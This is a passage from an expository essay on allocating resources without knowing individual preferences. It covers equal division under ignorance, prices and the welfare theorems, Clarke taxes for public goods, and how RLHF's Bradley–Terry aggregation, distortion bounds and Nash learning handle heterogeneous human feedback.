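The economists I. M. D. Little and J. de V. Graaff denied that not knowing who has which utility function justifies treating every matching as equally likely. Little wrote in 1950 that "from complete ignorance nothing but complete ignorance can follow." A planner can avoid part of this objection by drawing lots. If it tosses a fair coin to decide who gets the 80 and who gets the 20, each utility function is equally likely to be matched with either share, whichever man has it. Equal division is therefore at least as good in expectation as any unequal division assigned by lot. However, this gives the planner no reason to prefer equal shares to giving one particular man the 80 without a draw.

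Sen also found a way to avoid the probabilities, assuming only that each person might have any of the utility functions and that no function falls without limit. Equal division then maximises the lowest level of social welfare that could result. In the example, equal shares guarantee social welfare of 21.2, while the 80–20 split could yield as little as 17.9. Maximin here applies to the worst matching of utility functions to people, not to the worst-off person as in Rawls's theory.

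Maximin is a very cautious way to handle uncertainty. Stewart imagines an option that yields 10⁶⁰ in 99 of 100 possible states of the world and a ten-millionth in the remaining one. Maximin ranks this below an option that yields a millionth in every state. Few people would choose that way, at least if they thought the numbers measured how good each outcome was.

Stewart's own approach uses imprecise probabilities. The planner considers every possible assignment of probabilities to the matchings, from certainty that one person is the wizard to certainty that the other is, rather than giving each matching the same probability. Decision theorists disagree about how to choose with probabilities like these. Under one cautious rule, the planner compares the lowest expected welfare each option could have and picks the option where it is highest. A more permissive rule, E-admissibility, allows any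 option that is best under at least one assignment.

To show the difference, Stewart divides $100 between two people with utilities x and √x. Equal shares always give a total utility of 50 + √50 ≈ 57.1. Giving one person $99.75 and the other 25 cents yields 100.25 if the larger share goes to the person with utility x, but about 10.2 if it goes to the other. The cautious rule favours equal shares, while E-admissibility allows both divisions, since a planner certain that the larger share was going to the person with utility x would choose the unequal one.

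Of the six rules Stewart considers, five allow equal division. The exception is an optimistic rule based only on each option's highest possible expected welfare. Two of the five also exclude every other division if the social welfare function is strictly averse to inequality. So Little and Graaff were wrong to think nothing follows from complete ignorance. But under most of these rules, equal division is one acceptable choice among several, which is a much weaker conclusion than Lerner wanted.

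Real planners seldom know so little. A town council may well know which residents use wheelchairs. *Generalized Probabilistic Egalitarianism* (Thistle, 2007) relaxes several of Lerner's assumptions, including equal probabilities, and finds a trade-off between how well the planner can measure and compare utilities and how much it must know about who has which utility function.

### Tea, coffee and choice

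Suppose one resident drinks only tea, another drinks only coffee, and the planner has one packet of each but doesn't know who drinks which. The right packet is worth 1 to each resident and the wrong one is worth nothing. If the planner gives each resident one packet at random, total welfare is 2 half the time and 0 the other half, so it averages 1. If the planner splits each packet equally, and half a packet is worth half as much, total welfare is always 1.

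Lerner's reasoning still holds here, since no blind division does better on average than equal shares. But the best blind division achieves only half of what is possible. If ten people each want a different drink and there is one packet of each, handing every person a packet blindly gives one of them, on average, the drink they want.

The planner could instead put the packets on a table and let the residents choose, which would give a total of 2. It could also hand the packets out at random and let the residents swap. Either way, the residents act on their own preferences, which the planner doesn't have to collect or even observe. This is the simplest way for a system to serve preferences without learning them.

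Choice works here because the planner happened to stock one packet of each drink. If it had bought two packets of tea, swapping would not have helped the coffee drinker. Equal shares of money let people choose from everything on sale, and Waldfogel's gift surveys suggest that this wider choice is quite valuable, but someone still has to decide how much coffee to grow and roast.

### Prices and the first welfare theorem

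Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that prices solve this problem. He described the task of an economy as making the best use of resources "for ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". Facts about production are just as scattered. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle. Such facts change daily, and Hayek thought a central office could not receive them as statistics, because statisticians must lump together things that differ in place and quality.

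In his example, a new use for tin appears or a tin mine closes. The price rises, and people who use tin for less valuable purposes switch to something else. Demand for substitutes then rises, and so do their prices. Almost none of these people need to know why tin has become scarce. They compare the new price with what the tin is worth to them, which they know better than anyone else does.

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) describes Hayek's essay as a reply mainly to Oskar Lange and Lerner, who had argued that a planning board could direct an economy by setting prices and production targets. Lerner therefore saw prices as a tool for planners, and he also favoured equal incomes when dividing income without knowing who values what. The two ideas fit together because equal incomes settle how much each person can spend, while prices guide what she spends it on.

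Hayek claimed only that prices move people in the right direction, and he admitted that the adjustments are probably never perfect. Economists have a more exact result for an idealised market. According to the first welfare theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. In a competitive equilibrium, everyone buys the bundle she likes best among those she can afford, and supply equals demand for every good.

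The proof for a fixed stock of goods is by contradiction. Suppose the same goods could be redistributed to make one person better off and nobody worse off. At the going prices, the person who gains could not have afforded her new bundle, or she would already have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one, or they could have bought it and had money left over for something more. The new allocation would then cost more in total than the old one, which is impossible because it contains the same goods at the same prices.

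The theorem requires that no buyer or seller be large enough to influence prices, and that people know what they are buying and always want a little more of something. Everything that matters to them must also have a price, so that one person's consumption can't affect anyone else except through the market. Lorries that keep residents awake at night violate this condition unless their owners have to pay for the noise.

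Even when all the conditions hold, Pareto efficiency is a much weaker standard than collective welfare. If one resident owned all the tea and coffee and enjoyed every packet, leaving everything with her would be efficient. The theorem requires no comparisons between people, so we can't use it to judge whether a poor resident's first packet of tea matters more than a rich resident's tenth. In a market the packet goes to whoever will pay more. People's preferences shape the outcome without any planner learning them, but they count in proportion to people's money. A system that relied on markets to serve everyone would still have to decide who starts with what.

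### How much people must communicate

Prices seem to use information remarkably efficiently. In *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, Nisan and Segal (2006) prove that any procedure guaranteed to find the best allocation must also reveal prices that support it. The best allocation is the one with the highest total value, measured in money, and prices support it if each person would choose what she has received at those prices. These prices may differ from person to person, and a bundle may cost more or less than the sum of its parts.

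To see why, imagine that people have answered enough questions to prove that some allocation is the best. Compare it with any alternative. The answers put an upper limit on how much each person could gain from switching to the alternative, and we can use this limit as the extra price that person would pay for it. If the limits for everyone added up to more than zero, the answers would be consistent with valuations that made the alternative better, so they would not prove that the original allocation was the best. Anyone who has learnt enough to identify the best allocation has therefore learnt enough to calculate supporting prices. This is true even if everyone answers honestly, so it does not depend on the need to give people a reason to tell the truth.

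The prices themselves may be very complicated. If a family values a bus pass only together with a swimming pass, separate prices for the two don't describe what the family wants. L different items can form 2ᴸ − 1 bundles, which is more than a billion for 30 items. Nisan and Segal show that, when people's valuations can take any form, finding the best allocation between two people can require as much communication as a full description of one person's preferences. Even guaranteeing a better result than selling all the items together to a single bidder requires an amount of communication that grows exponentially with the number of items.

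Hayek's claim that a few numbers are enough is therefore true only of some economies. Earlier economists had proved that prices require the least communication in convex economies, where goods are finely divisible and there are no economies of scale. Nisan and Segal show that one price per item is also enough if the items are substitutes in a certain technical sense, and that if the items are identical, finding an allocation close to the best requires only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the number of items. Food rations and hours of electricity are roughly like this, but thirty different medical, transport and leisure services that interact with one another are not.

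AI may make these conversations less tiring. In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) built language-model agents that question bidders in ordinary language and then represent them in an auction of several items. In their tests, the best design came close to the most valuable allocation with a fifth as many questions as a standard method. That would save bidders considerable effort, but the agents would still have to learn each bidder's preferences.

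### Whether AI could replace prices

Hayek thought that nobody could gather all this knowledge in one place. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens his case by turning local know-how into data that a firm can move and by letting its headquarters process more of it. A shopkeeper might once have known better than any distant executive that a certain customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream. Walmart can now learn such things at its headquarters from detailed sales data.

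In their model, headquarters coordinates N similar local managers but can process information from only K of them. Coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort by λ, and a manager acting alone can get a fraction α of that return. Central ownership is certain to create more value if λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). With 100 shops, capacity for 20 and α = 0.5, λ would have to exceed about 7.6. If AI let headquarters process information from all 100, a λ of just over 1.5 would be enough.

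Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI could just as well move knowledge from headquarters to local managers. Headquarters often has marketing and supply skills that local managers lack, and AI might give a single café owner the demand forecasts that only a chain could once afford. He also doubts that a model of firms can support sweeping conclusions about command economies. He seems right, especially about preferences. Walmart knows about the peppermint ice cream because customers chose it and paid for it in a shop where they could have bought something else. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves note that predictive models work less well when preferences are highly idiosyncratic, although they expect such limits to matter less as AI improves.

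*Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a paper on why capitalism persists, turns this dependence on market data into a general objection. An AI planner would train on records of what people chose when they faced prices. If it abolished prices, it would get no new records and would increasingly have to learn from its own decisions. It could ask people what they want, but they could ask for everything unless they had to give something up in return, and that requirement would bring prices back.

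This is a strong argument against abolishing prices but a weak one against planning with them. Lange proposed that a planning board set prices by trial and error, raising them during shortages and lowering them during surpluses. An AI system could do the same and adjust more quickly, while consumers continued to make real choices with limited budgets. Boettke and Giguère, in *Markets and Machines*, would object that markets also discover information that no planner has at the start. That objection is strongest for new products, because nobody can have revealed a preference for something that doesn't yet exist.

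There is little experimental evidence on either side. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) compares a computational planner with a market in a simulated economy of 150 sectors. The planner's average welfare loss is 0.10 and the market's is 0.31, on a scale that includes unmet needs, inequality and pollution. But the planner has direct access to a table showing which industries supply which others, and the market's firms do not use it. In a typical simulated world, about 41 per cent of sectors have no firm. Fernández Salguero also sets the planner's rights violations to zero, and therefore does not treat the result as evidence that planning works better in reality.

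AI agents could also change markets by shopping for people. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) considers what happens if these agents misjudge what their owners want. In large markets, this doesn't distort prices if the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. But the mistakes probably aren't independent if millions of people use agents that run on the same few models. If those models all overestimated how much people care about fast delivery, for example, prices would reflect the error as if it were a real preference.

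### Goods that everyone shares

The goods discussed so far are ones that one person can have without the others. Suppose instead that three neighbours, Amir, Beth and Carl, are considering a street lamp that costs 90. It is worth 50 to Amir, 40 to Beth and 10 to Carl. The total value is 100, so the lamp is worth buying, but no one would buy it alone. The neighbours also can't each choose their own amount of street lighting, and there is nothing to swap.

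They could each pledge money and buy the lamp if the pledges reached 90. But the lamp would light the street for everyone, including those who didn't pay. Carl can pledge nothing and still walk home in the light, since 50 from Amir and 40 from Beth are just enough. If Amir also pledges 1 less than his full value, hoping that Carl will make up the difference, the pledges come to 89 and they don't get the lamp. Economists call holding back like this free riding. A tea drinker who pretends not to want tea goes without it, but Carl loses nothing by pretending not to want the lamp, as long as the others pay for it.

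Suppose instead that the town charges each of them 30 and asks what the lamp is worth to them. Their answers no longer affect their share of the cost, so Amir and Beth have a reason to exaggerate and Carl has a reason to say that he hates the lamp. A vote would remove the benefit of exaggerating but ignore how strongly people feel. If the lamp were worth 35, 35 and 10 to them, two of the three would vote for it even though its total value of 80 is less than its cost.

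Under the Clarke tax, named after the economist Edward Clarke, no one acting alone can gain by lying. Everyone pays an equal share of the cost and reports their net gain, the value they place on the lamp minus that share. The town buys the lamp if the reports add up to more than zero. Anyone whose report changes the decision also pays a tax equal to the net loss that the change causes the others, calculated from the others' reports.

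| Neighbour | Value of lamp | Share of cost | Net gain | Others' net gains added up | Clarke tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 50 | 30 | +20 | −10 | 10 |
| Beth | 40 | 30 | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| Carl | 10 | 30 | −20 | +30 | 0 |

The net gains add up to 10, so the town buys the lamp. Without Amir, the total would be −10 and the town wouldn't buy it, so he pays a tax of 10. Beth and Carl pay no tax, because Beth's report costs the other two nothing overall, since their net gains cancel out, and Carl's doesn't change the decision.

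Amir can't improve his position by lying. If he reported a net gain of 1,000, his tax would still be 10, because it depends only on what the others report. If he reported less than 10, he would lose the lamp, which is still worth 10 to him after he pays his share and the tax. If his true net gain were only 5, he could secure the lamp by exaggerating, but he would pay a tax of 10 for a benefit of 5. Fernández Salguero explains that these mechanisms work by making each participant take account of how their report affects everyone else. They assume that each person's gains and losses can be expressed in money.

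The tax keeps the neighbours honest, but the town can't return it to them in a way that depends on their reports, or they would have a reason to lie again. If the money leaves the street, the neighbours together lose 10 in tax, which is all they gained from the lamp. Carl also ends up 20 worse off, since he pays 30 for something worth 10 to him. Charging Amir 45, Beth 36 and Carl 9 would leave all three better off, but the town would first have to know what the lamp was worth to each of them.

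The tax also fails if neighbours collude. The street shouldn't buy the earlier lamp, worth 35, 35 and 10, but Amir and Beth could get it bought by agreeing to report net gains of 50 each instead of 5. Neither would pay any tax, because either report would be enough without the other. The tax also measures everything in money, so a rich person's mild wish can outweigh a poor person's urgent need, as it can in a market.

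An anonymous survey would be enough to decide whether a town should buy a shared good, such as a street lamp, if everyone answered honestly. The Clarke tax gives people a reason to be honest, but only by charging them based on their answers, so the town has to know who gave each answer.

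## Learning a population's average instead of each person's preferences

A survey can ask people how much a street lamp is worth to them, but few people could put a number on how much better one chatbot answer is than another. Developers who use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore collect comparisons between answers, often without recording who made which choice. If enough of these comparisons revealed which answer had the highest average utility, a system could maximise total welfare without knowing what any particular person prefers.

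### Votes that add up to utility

Suppose three people must choose between A and B. The first values A at 0.6 and B at 0.4, the second values them at 0.7 and 0.3, and the third at 0.1 and 0.9. If everyone votes for their favourite, A wins by two votes to one. But B has the higher total utility, 1.6 against 1.4, because the third person cares much more about the outcome than the other two do.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes a voting method from Caragiannis and Procaccia (2011) that would get this right. Each person votes at random, choosing each option with a probability equal to her utility for it, and the votes can be counted without knowing who cast them. The first person votes for A 60 per cent of the time and for B 40 per cent of the time. The expected number of votes is 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 1.4 for A and 1.6 for B, which are the total utilities.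 With only three voters, A would still win by luck about 47 per cent of the time, but with a thousand voters of each kind it would win only about once in 100,000 elections.

This works only if people vote that way. The first two people would do better by always voting for A, and if they did, the result would again be an ordinary vote. Each person's utilities must also add up to 1, so everyone has the same total. This way of comparing people is an assumption, and it could be wrong if the choice matters far more to some of them than to others.

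### Noisy comparisons

People choose somewhat inconsistently, especially between options they like almost equally. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) analysed a survey in which people repeatedly chose which of two patients should get a kidney. When a question was repeated, respondents gave a different answer 6.9 per cent of the time.

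The Bradley–Terry model, which most RLHF systems use, treats this inconsistency as a sign of how strongly people feel. If a person's utilities for answers x and y are u(x) and u(y), she chooses x with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). When the utilities are equal, she chooses x half the time. β, which is the same for everyone, determines how quickly her choices become predictable as the gap between the utilities grows. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and β = 5, she chooses the better answer 73 per cent of the time when the gap is 0.2, and 99.3 per cent of the time when it is 1.

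If one person answered the same question many times, afresh each time, we could work backwards from 73 per cent to a gap of 0.2. We can't do this for a crowd, because the formula is not linear. A gap of 1 is five times as large as a gap of 0.2, but it moves the probability only about twice as far from 50 per cent. Pooling everyone's choices therefore gives strong preferences too little weight.

Suppose a chatbot can explain a prescription in plain or technical language. A quarter of its users can't follow the technical answer and prefer the plain one by 1 point, while the rest prefer the technical one by 0.2 points. On average, the plain answer is better by 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.10 points. But the first group chooses it in 99.3 per cent of comparisons and the rest in 26.9 per cent, so it wins only 0.25 × 0.993 + 0.75 × 0.269 = 45 per cent overall.

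In a different population, everyone might prefer the technical answer by 0.04. The technical answer would again win 55 per cent of comparisons. If each person makes one anonymous choice, no amount of data can distinguish these two populations, even though the plain answer is better for the first and the technical answer for the second.

People can also choose inconsistently for reasons other than weak preferences. If a careful reader and a hurried reader have the same preferences, the careful reader will choose more consistently, and the model will estimate hers as stronger. Using one β for everybody assumes that a given amount of inconsistency indicates the same strength of preference in every person. This again puts people's utilities on a common scale without evidence that they belong there.

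### The mythical user

RLHF fits one score to each answer, as if one person had made all the choices. Gölz and colleagues call this person a "mythical user". In the example, the mythical user prefers the technical answer by 0.04, which is not true of anyone in the first population.

When there are more than two answers, the scores rank them by Borda score, which is the share of comparisons an answer wins against randomly drawn rivals. If every rival is equally likely to be drawn, the ranking is the same as under the Borda count in an election.

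Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that the learned scores rank answers in the same order as their Borda scores. Training adjusts the learned scores until the predicted choices fit the real ones as closely as possible. If the scores predicted too few wins for an answer, raising that answer's score would improve the fit, so at the best fit every answer's predicted share of wins equals its actual share, which is its Borda score. Since a higher learned score means more predicted wins against any rival, the two rankings agree. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer, whereas a real reward model has to generalise from a small sample. The underlying equation is much older than AI, appearing in work by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and several people rediscovered it, including Bradley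 and Terry.

An answer with a high Borda score is acceptable to many people, which can make it bland. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) illustrates this with three equally common types of reader who compare summaries.

| Summary | Utility to type A | Utility to type B | Utility to type C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
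| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

With β = 1, the medium summary beats each of the others in 50.3 per cent of comparisons, so it has the highest Borda score even though it has the lowest average utility. Types A and B each love one summary, but how much they love it has little effect on the model's scores.

The ranking also depends on which answers the developers compare. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, half the users value three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer is the best on average. It also has the highest Borda score if the third answer makes up 2 per cent of those drawn for comparison, but if the third makes up 4 per cent, the first answer scores highest. Users' preferences are the same in both cases, but the first answer does better against the third than the second does, so it gains more when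 the third is drawn more often.

Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, using the answers to estimate how much different groups valued each option. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions, or 20 per cent, and the top option for 136. This suggests the problem occurs in practice but is far from universal. The surveys are an imperfect test, because many questions don't ask people to choose something for everyone. For example, one asked how likely people were to consider an electric car for their next vehicle, and "not at all likely" is not an outcome a system could provide to everyone.

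The effect matters for comparing AI systems as well as training them. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, asks users to choose between answers from two unnamed models and fits a Bradley–Terry score to each model. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, which could affect the ranking, but they have not shown that the current ranking is wrong.

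Some developers discard even more information about strength. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems are trained only on the majority's choice when people disagree, so a split of 55 to 45 looks the same as a split of 99 to 1.

### How bad the worst case can be

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method achieves, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect. In the prescription example, suppose the plain answer is worth 1 to a quarter of users and 0 to the rest, while the technical answer is worth 0 to that quarter and 0.2 to the rest. The averages are 0.25 and 0.15, so choosing the technical answer gives a ratio of about 1.67.

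In worse cases, comparisons give no information about which answer has the highest average utility. Suppose there are many possible answers, and about 2.5 per cent of people value answer a at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values answer a at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. Answer a then has an average utility of about 0.025, roughly 2.5 times that of any other answer. But at β = 5, the two groups' preferences cancel out, so answer a wins half its comparisons against every rival. All other pairs also split evenly, because nobody prefers either answer, so no method can find answer a except by guessing.

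This is the idea behind their lower bound. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

K = (β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β).

K measures how much the Bradley–Terry curve underweights strong preferences relative to weak ones. At β = 5, a tiny preference moves the win rate by 1.25 per unit of utility, while the strongest preference moves it by only 0.49 per unit. K is the ratio of the two, about 2.53. Collecting more anonymous comparisons doesn't help, because the loss comes from the shape of the curve.

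Without a limit on how far training can change the model, RLHF has a distortion greater than K and at most K². For large β, this distortion is at least about β, which is twice the lower bound.

| β | Chance of choosing an answer preferred by 0.2 | K, the best possible guarantee | K², the upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 73% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 88% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

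When people choose almost at random, the curve is nearly straight and pooling does little harm. The bounds get worse as people become more decisive, because a slight preference and a strong one then produce almost the same choices.

These ratios can make a small loss look large. In the example with 2.5 per cent of people, missing the best answer loses an average of 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing the technical explanation has a less extreme ratio but loses 0.10, more than six times as much, so a developer who cared about total welfare would worry more about the prescription.

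Developers also limit how far training can move a language model from its original behaviour, which makes RLHF's worst case much worse. Gölz and colleagues imagine three answers, a, b and c. Nearly all the comparisons involve c, but the original model almost never produces it, and the limit prevents training from changing that. Training can therefore only shift the model between a and b, whose scores depend almost entirely on how often each beats c.

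Suppose that β = 10 and that one person in 5,000 values b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Both a and b almost always lose to c, but b loses slightly less often because a few people strongly prefer it. RLHF therefore chooses b over a, although b has an average utility of 0.0002 and a has an average of about 0.1. The average for a is about 500 times as high, and in cases like this the ratio grows exponentially with β.

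The example requires a large mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the model can give. Nobody has proved that RLHF's distortion can be this bad when developers draw the comparisons from the model's own answers.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a game between two players instead of fitting a single score to each answer. Each player chooses a mix of answers to maximize how often a randomly chosen person prefers an answer from its mix to one from the other player's. The method looks for an equilibrium, a mix that no other mix beats more than half the time.

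In the earlier example of the town, majority preferences between the library, the pool and the bus form a circle. If a player always picked the same option, the opponent could choose one that beat it two thirds of the time. So in equilibrium, each player picks each option a third of the time. Social choice theorists call this voting rule maximal lotteries.

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has a distortion of at most K, the best guarantee any method can offer with one comparison per person. No mix beats the equilibrium on average, not even the mix with the highest average utility. Converting this result about win rates into one about utilities introduces a factor of K. The proof for RLHF requires that conversion twice, which gives K². The guarantee for Nash learning also holds regardless of how developers sample the comparisons or how tightly they limit changes to the model.

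But Nash learning doesn't solve the prescription problem. The technical answer wins 55 per cent of comparisons, so the equilibrium is always to give the technical answer, and likewise always to write the medium summary, which narrowly beats both alternatives. Nash learning protects against the most extreme failures of RLHF, but when one answer beats all the others, it always chooses that answer, however slim the majority.

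Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object to this on grounds of representation. If slightly more than half of people prefer one answer, both RLHF and Nash learning can give that answer every time, and a tiny shift in opinion would reverse the result. They want each answer's probability to reflect the share of people who rank it first. If everyone cares equally, though, always giving the more popular answer maximises total utility, so proportional answers would be fairer to the minority but would slightly reduce the total.

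Pairwise comparisons can't even be used to work out how many people rank each option first. Suppose half of a town ranks the library above the pool and the pool above the bus, and the other half has the opposite ranking. Every pair of options splits 50–50. In a second town, half rank the pool above the library and the library above the bus, and the other half has the reverse ranking. Every pair splits 50–50 there too, but nobody ranks the library first, whereas half of the first town does. To address this, Kim and colleagues work out which population shares are consistent with the data and choose a policy roughly proportional to those shares.

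### When one comparison per person is enough

In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove that one comparison per person can be enough to find the answer with the highest average utility. This result is compatible with the lower bound from Gölz and colleagues because it assumes much more about people's preferences.

Language models represent text as long lists of numbers. Ge and colleagues suppose that a person's utility from an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's numbers, with weights that differ from person to person. If φ is the list for an answer and θ is a person's list of weights, her utility is θ · φ, the sum of each number times its weight. The population's average utility is then θ̄ · φ, where θ̄ is the average of everyone's weights. A system that has θ̄, the "average voter", can rank every possible answer by average utility without having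 anyone's own weights.

With this structure, a system can measure how strongly people feel by asking them to trade one thing against another. Suppose answers differ in how plain they are and how well they cite sources. A quarter of people care only about plainness, giving it a weight of 1 and sources a weight of 0. The rest prefer technical language, so they give plainness a weight of −0.2 and sources a weight of 0.98. As before, plain language is better on average by 0.10. In a second population, the minority's weights are the same but the majority's are −0.5 and 0.87, so technical language is better on average by 0.125.

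If answers differ only in plainness and people choose without noise, both populations choose technical language 75 per cent of the time. But suppose the plain answer also has better sources, by 0.3. In the first population, the majority gains 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.29 from the sources and loses 0.2 from the plain language, so everyone chooses the plain answer. In the second, the majority gains 0.26 and loses 0.5, so only a quarter of people choose it. A system could ask some people to compare answers that differ only in plainness and others to compare answers that also differ in sources, and it could then identify the population from one choice per person.

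To find the average voter in general, the system asks about randomly chosen directions, each a particular combination of differences between two answers. The directions any one person says yes to are spread evenly around her own weights, θ. So if we count a yes as the direction itself and a no as zero, the average of her answers points the same way as θ and has the same length for everybody. Averaging over many people, each asked a single question, then gives a fixed multiple of θ̄. This resembles the random voting that Caragiannis and Procaccia described, since in both cases we can count something whose average is proportional to utility.

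The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Utilities are linear in the numbers that represent each answer. Gölz and colleagues allow any utilities at all, so a person's choice between two answers tells us nothing about how she would rank others.
- The system can generate a pair of answers that differ in any direction it likes. With a fixed collection of comparisons, earlier work by Ge and others found that no method can guarantee even a constant fraction of the best possible welfare.
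- Everyone's list of weights has the same length, so everyone cares equally strongly overall.

Ge and colleagues assume that everyone's weight vector has the same length. Suppose that people who need plain language depend on the chatbot three times as much as everyone else, so that all their weights should be three times as large. Their choices would be exactly the same, but the true average would move towards them. Comparisons without noise can't reveal this difference, and the assumption rules it out. Equal length treats people equally in one sense, but it may give too little weight to those who have the most at stake.

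It would also be hard to write answers that differ in exactly one direction, since a plainer explanation is usually also longer. Ge and colleagues describe their positive results as a theoretical ceiling that leaves the engineering problem of generating such answers unsolved. The results are still useful because they show that better questions can partly make up for knowing nothing about the people who answer them.

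One comparison per person is not enough to measure inequality. Suppose half the population has some list of weights and the other half has the opposite weights. Every comparison then splits the population 50–50 whatever the weights are, so the results can't be used to work them out. Every answer has an average utility of zero, but some answers leave everybody indifferent while others please one half and upset the other. A system that takes inequality into account has to distinguish between these two kinds of answer.

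Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences, though not which person holds which preferences. One comparison per person is enough if people respond only when their preference exceeds a fixed strength. With the full distribution, a system could penalise answers that divide people, or choose a small set of answers so that most people find one they like.

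### What a system needs to know about the people who answer

Developers can't always choose their questions so freely, so Shirali and colleagues ask what developers would need to know about the people answering. They assume that people belong to types with different utilities, and they prove that no method can reliably learn which answers have the highest average utility if it has no information about who made each choice.

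If we know which answers came from the same person, we can detect disagreement between people that separate answers can't reveal, even if we don't know who each person is. Take the two populations that both choose the technical prescription 55 per cent of the time, and suppose each person answers the question twice, independently. In the population where a quarter of people strongly prefer plain language, about 30 per cent of people choose the plain answer both times. In the population where everyone slightly prefers technical language, only about 20 per cent do.

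Real people asked the same question twice would remember their first answer, so Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict pairs of answers that the same person gives to different questions. They use this model to estimate how much people's preferences vary and to correct DPO (direct preference optimisation), the variant of RLHF without a separate reward model. The correction is only approximate, but linking two answers is much less intrusive than building a profile of each person, and a company could do it with a random code that it deletes afterwards.

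The right average can be learnt exactly from much richer data, in which someone of every type judges each pair of answers. In the prescription example, we could ask one person who prefers plain language and three who prefer technical language. With β = 5, all four choose the plain answer 1.9 per cent of the time and the technical answer 0.26 per cent of the time, so they are about 7.4 times as likely to agree on the plain answer as on the technical one. The natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2, and dividing it by β gives the four people's net preference for plain language, 0.4, or an average of 0.10 per person.

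This is correct, but it uses only about 2 per cent of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that when there are more than three types, methods that train directly on the choices cannot avoid this waste if they are to find the right answer given enough data. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores wastes less, but developers would need to know each person's type and pay for several models.

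Their experiment with a real language model suggests that ordinary training often does reasonably well. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on chatbot conversations and simulated three types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. A standard reward model agreed with the true average preference in 89.6 per cent of test cases, and one trained only on unanimous choices agreed in 93.9 per cent. For DPO, the figures were 67.4 and 71.7 per cent. These gains of about four percentage points are useful but much smaller than the worst-case bounds might suggest. However, the simulated users disagreed only about length, and real disagreements are more complicated.

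Even with information about types, a system couldn't pursue every idea of collective welfare. Shirali and colleagues show that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of utilities give a definite ranking from comparisons. For example, adding 10 to all of one type's utilities doesn't change that type's choices, because the differences between its utilities stay the same. It doesn't change the ranking by total utility either, but it can change which type is worst off. A system therefore can't use comparisons alone to apply maximin, which ranks outcomes by the utility of the worst off.

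### Anonymous and individually weighted data

Wojtowicz and colleagues compare anonymous training to a simple lottery that draws a labeller at random for each question and gives the answer that labeller chooses. If utilities are linear and the model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training, an RLHF model that answers according to its fitted probabilities produces the same expected welfare as this lottery. In the prescription example, such a model would give the plain answer 45 per cent of the time.

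Developers could instead give some people's choices more weight on particular questions. If they raised the weight of those who need plain language from 25 to about 49 per cent, the plain answer would win 62 per cent of the weighted comparisons. A single person who preferred it by 0.10 would choose it equally often, so ordinary RLHF would learn the true average. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that individual weights like these can recover any weighted average of people's preferences. If every person gets the same weight, RLHF can exactly reproduce at most one result, which need not be the average.

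The difficulty is finding the weights. To arrive at 49 per cent, developers must already know how strongly each group feels, and if they knew that, they could calculate the average directly. The theorem shows that developers can correct RLHF without replacing it, but they still need knowledge about individuals to do so.

Weighting also wouldn't stop people from exaggerating their preferences. The Bradley–Terry model treats consistent choices as strong preferences, so people can gain influence by choosing an option more consistently than their real preference would lead them to. If those who slightly prefer technical language always chose it, the technical answer would win 75 per cent of comparisons instead of 55. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this incentive to exaggerate exists whenever choices are noisy. It disappears if everyone always chooses their favourite, but then the data contain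 no direct information about how strong people's preferences are.

### How much people actually disagree

This matters less if people mostly want the same things. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated individual preferences from four datasets of real choices and tested how well the estimates predicted other choices by the same people.

| Dataset | What people chose between | Choices per person | Correct predictions | Main difference between people |
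|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | Two patients who need a kidney | 480 | 87.8% | Strength |
| 412 Food Rescue | Two recipients of donated food | 45 | 79.5% | Strength |
| Moral Machine | Two groups of characters in a trolley problem | 69 | 60.1% | Direction |
| Community Alignment | Two language-model answers | 57 | 74.5% | Direction |

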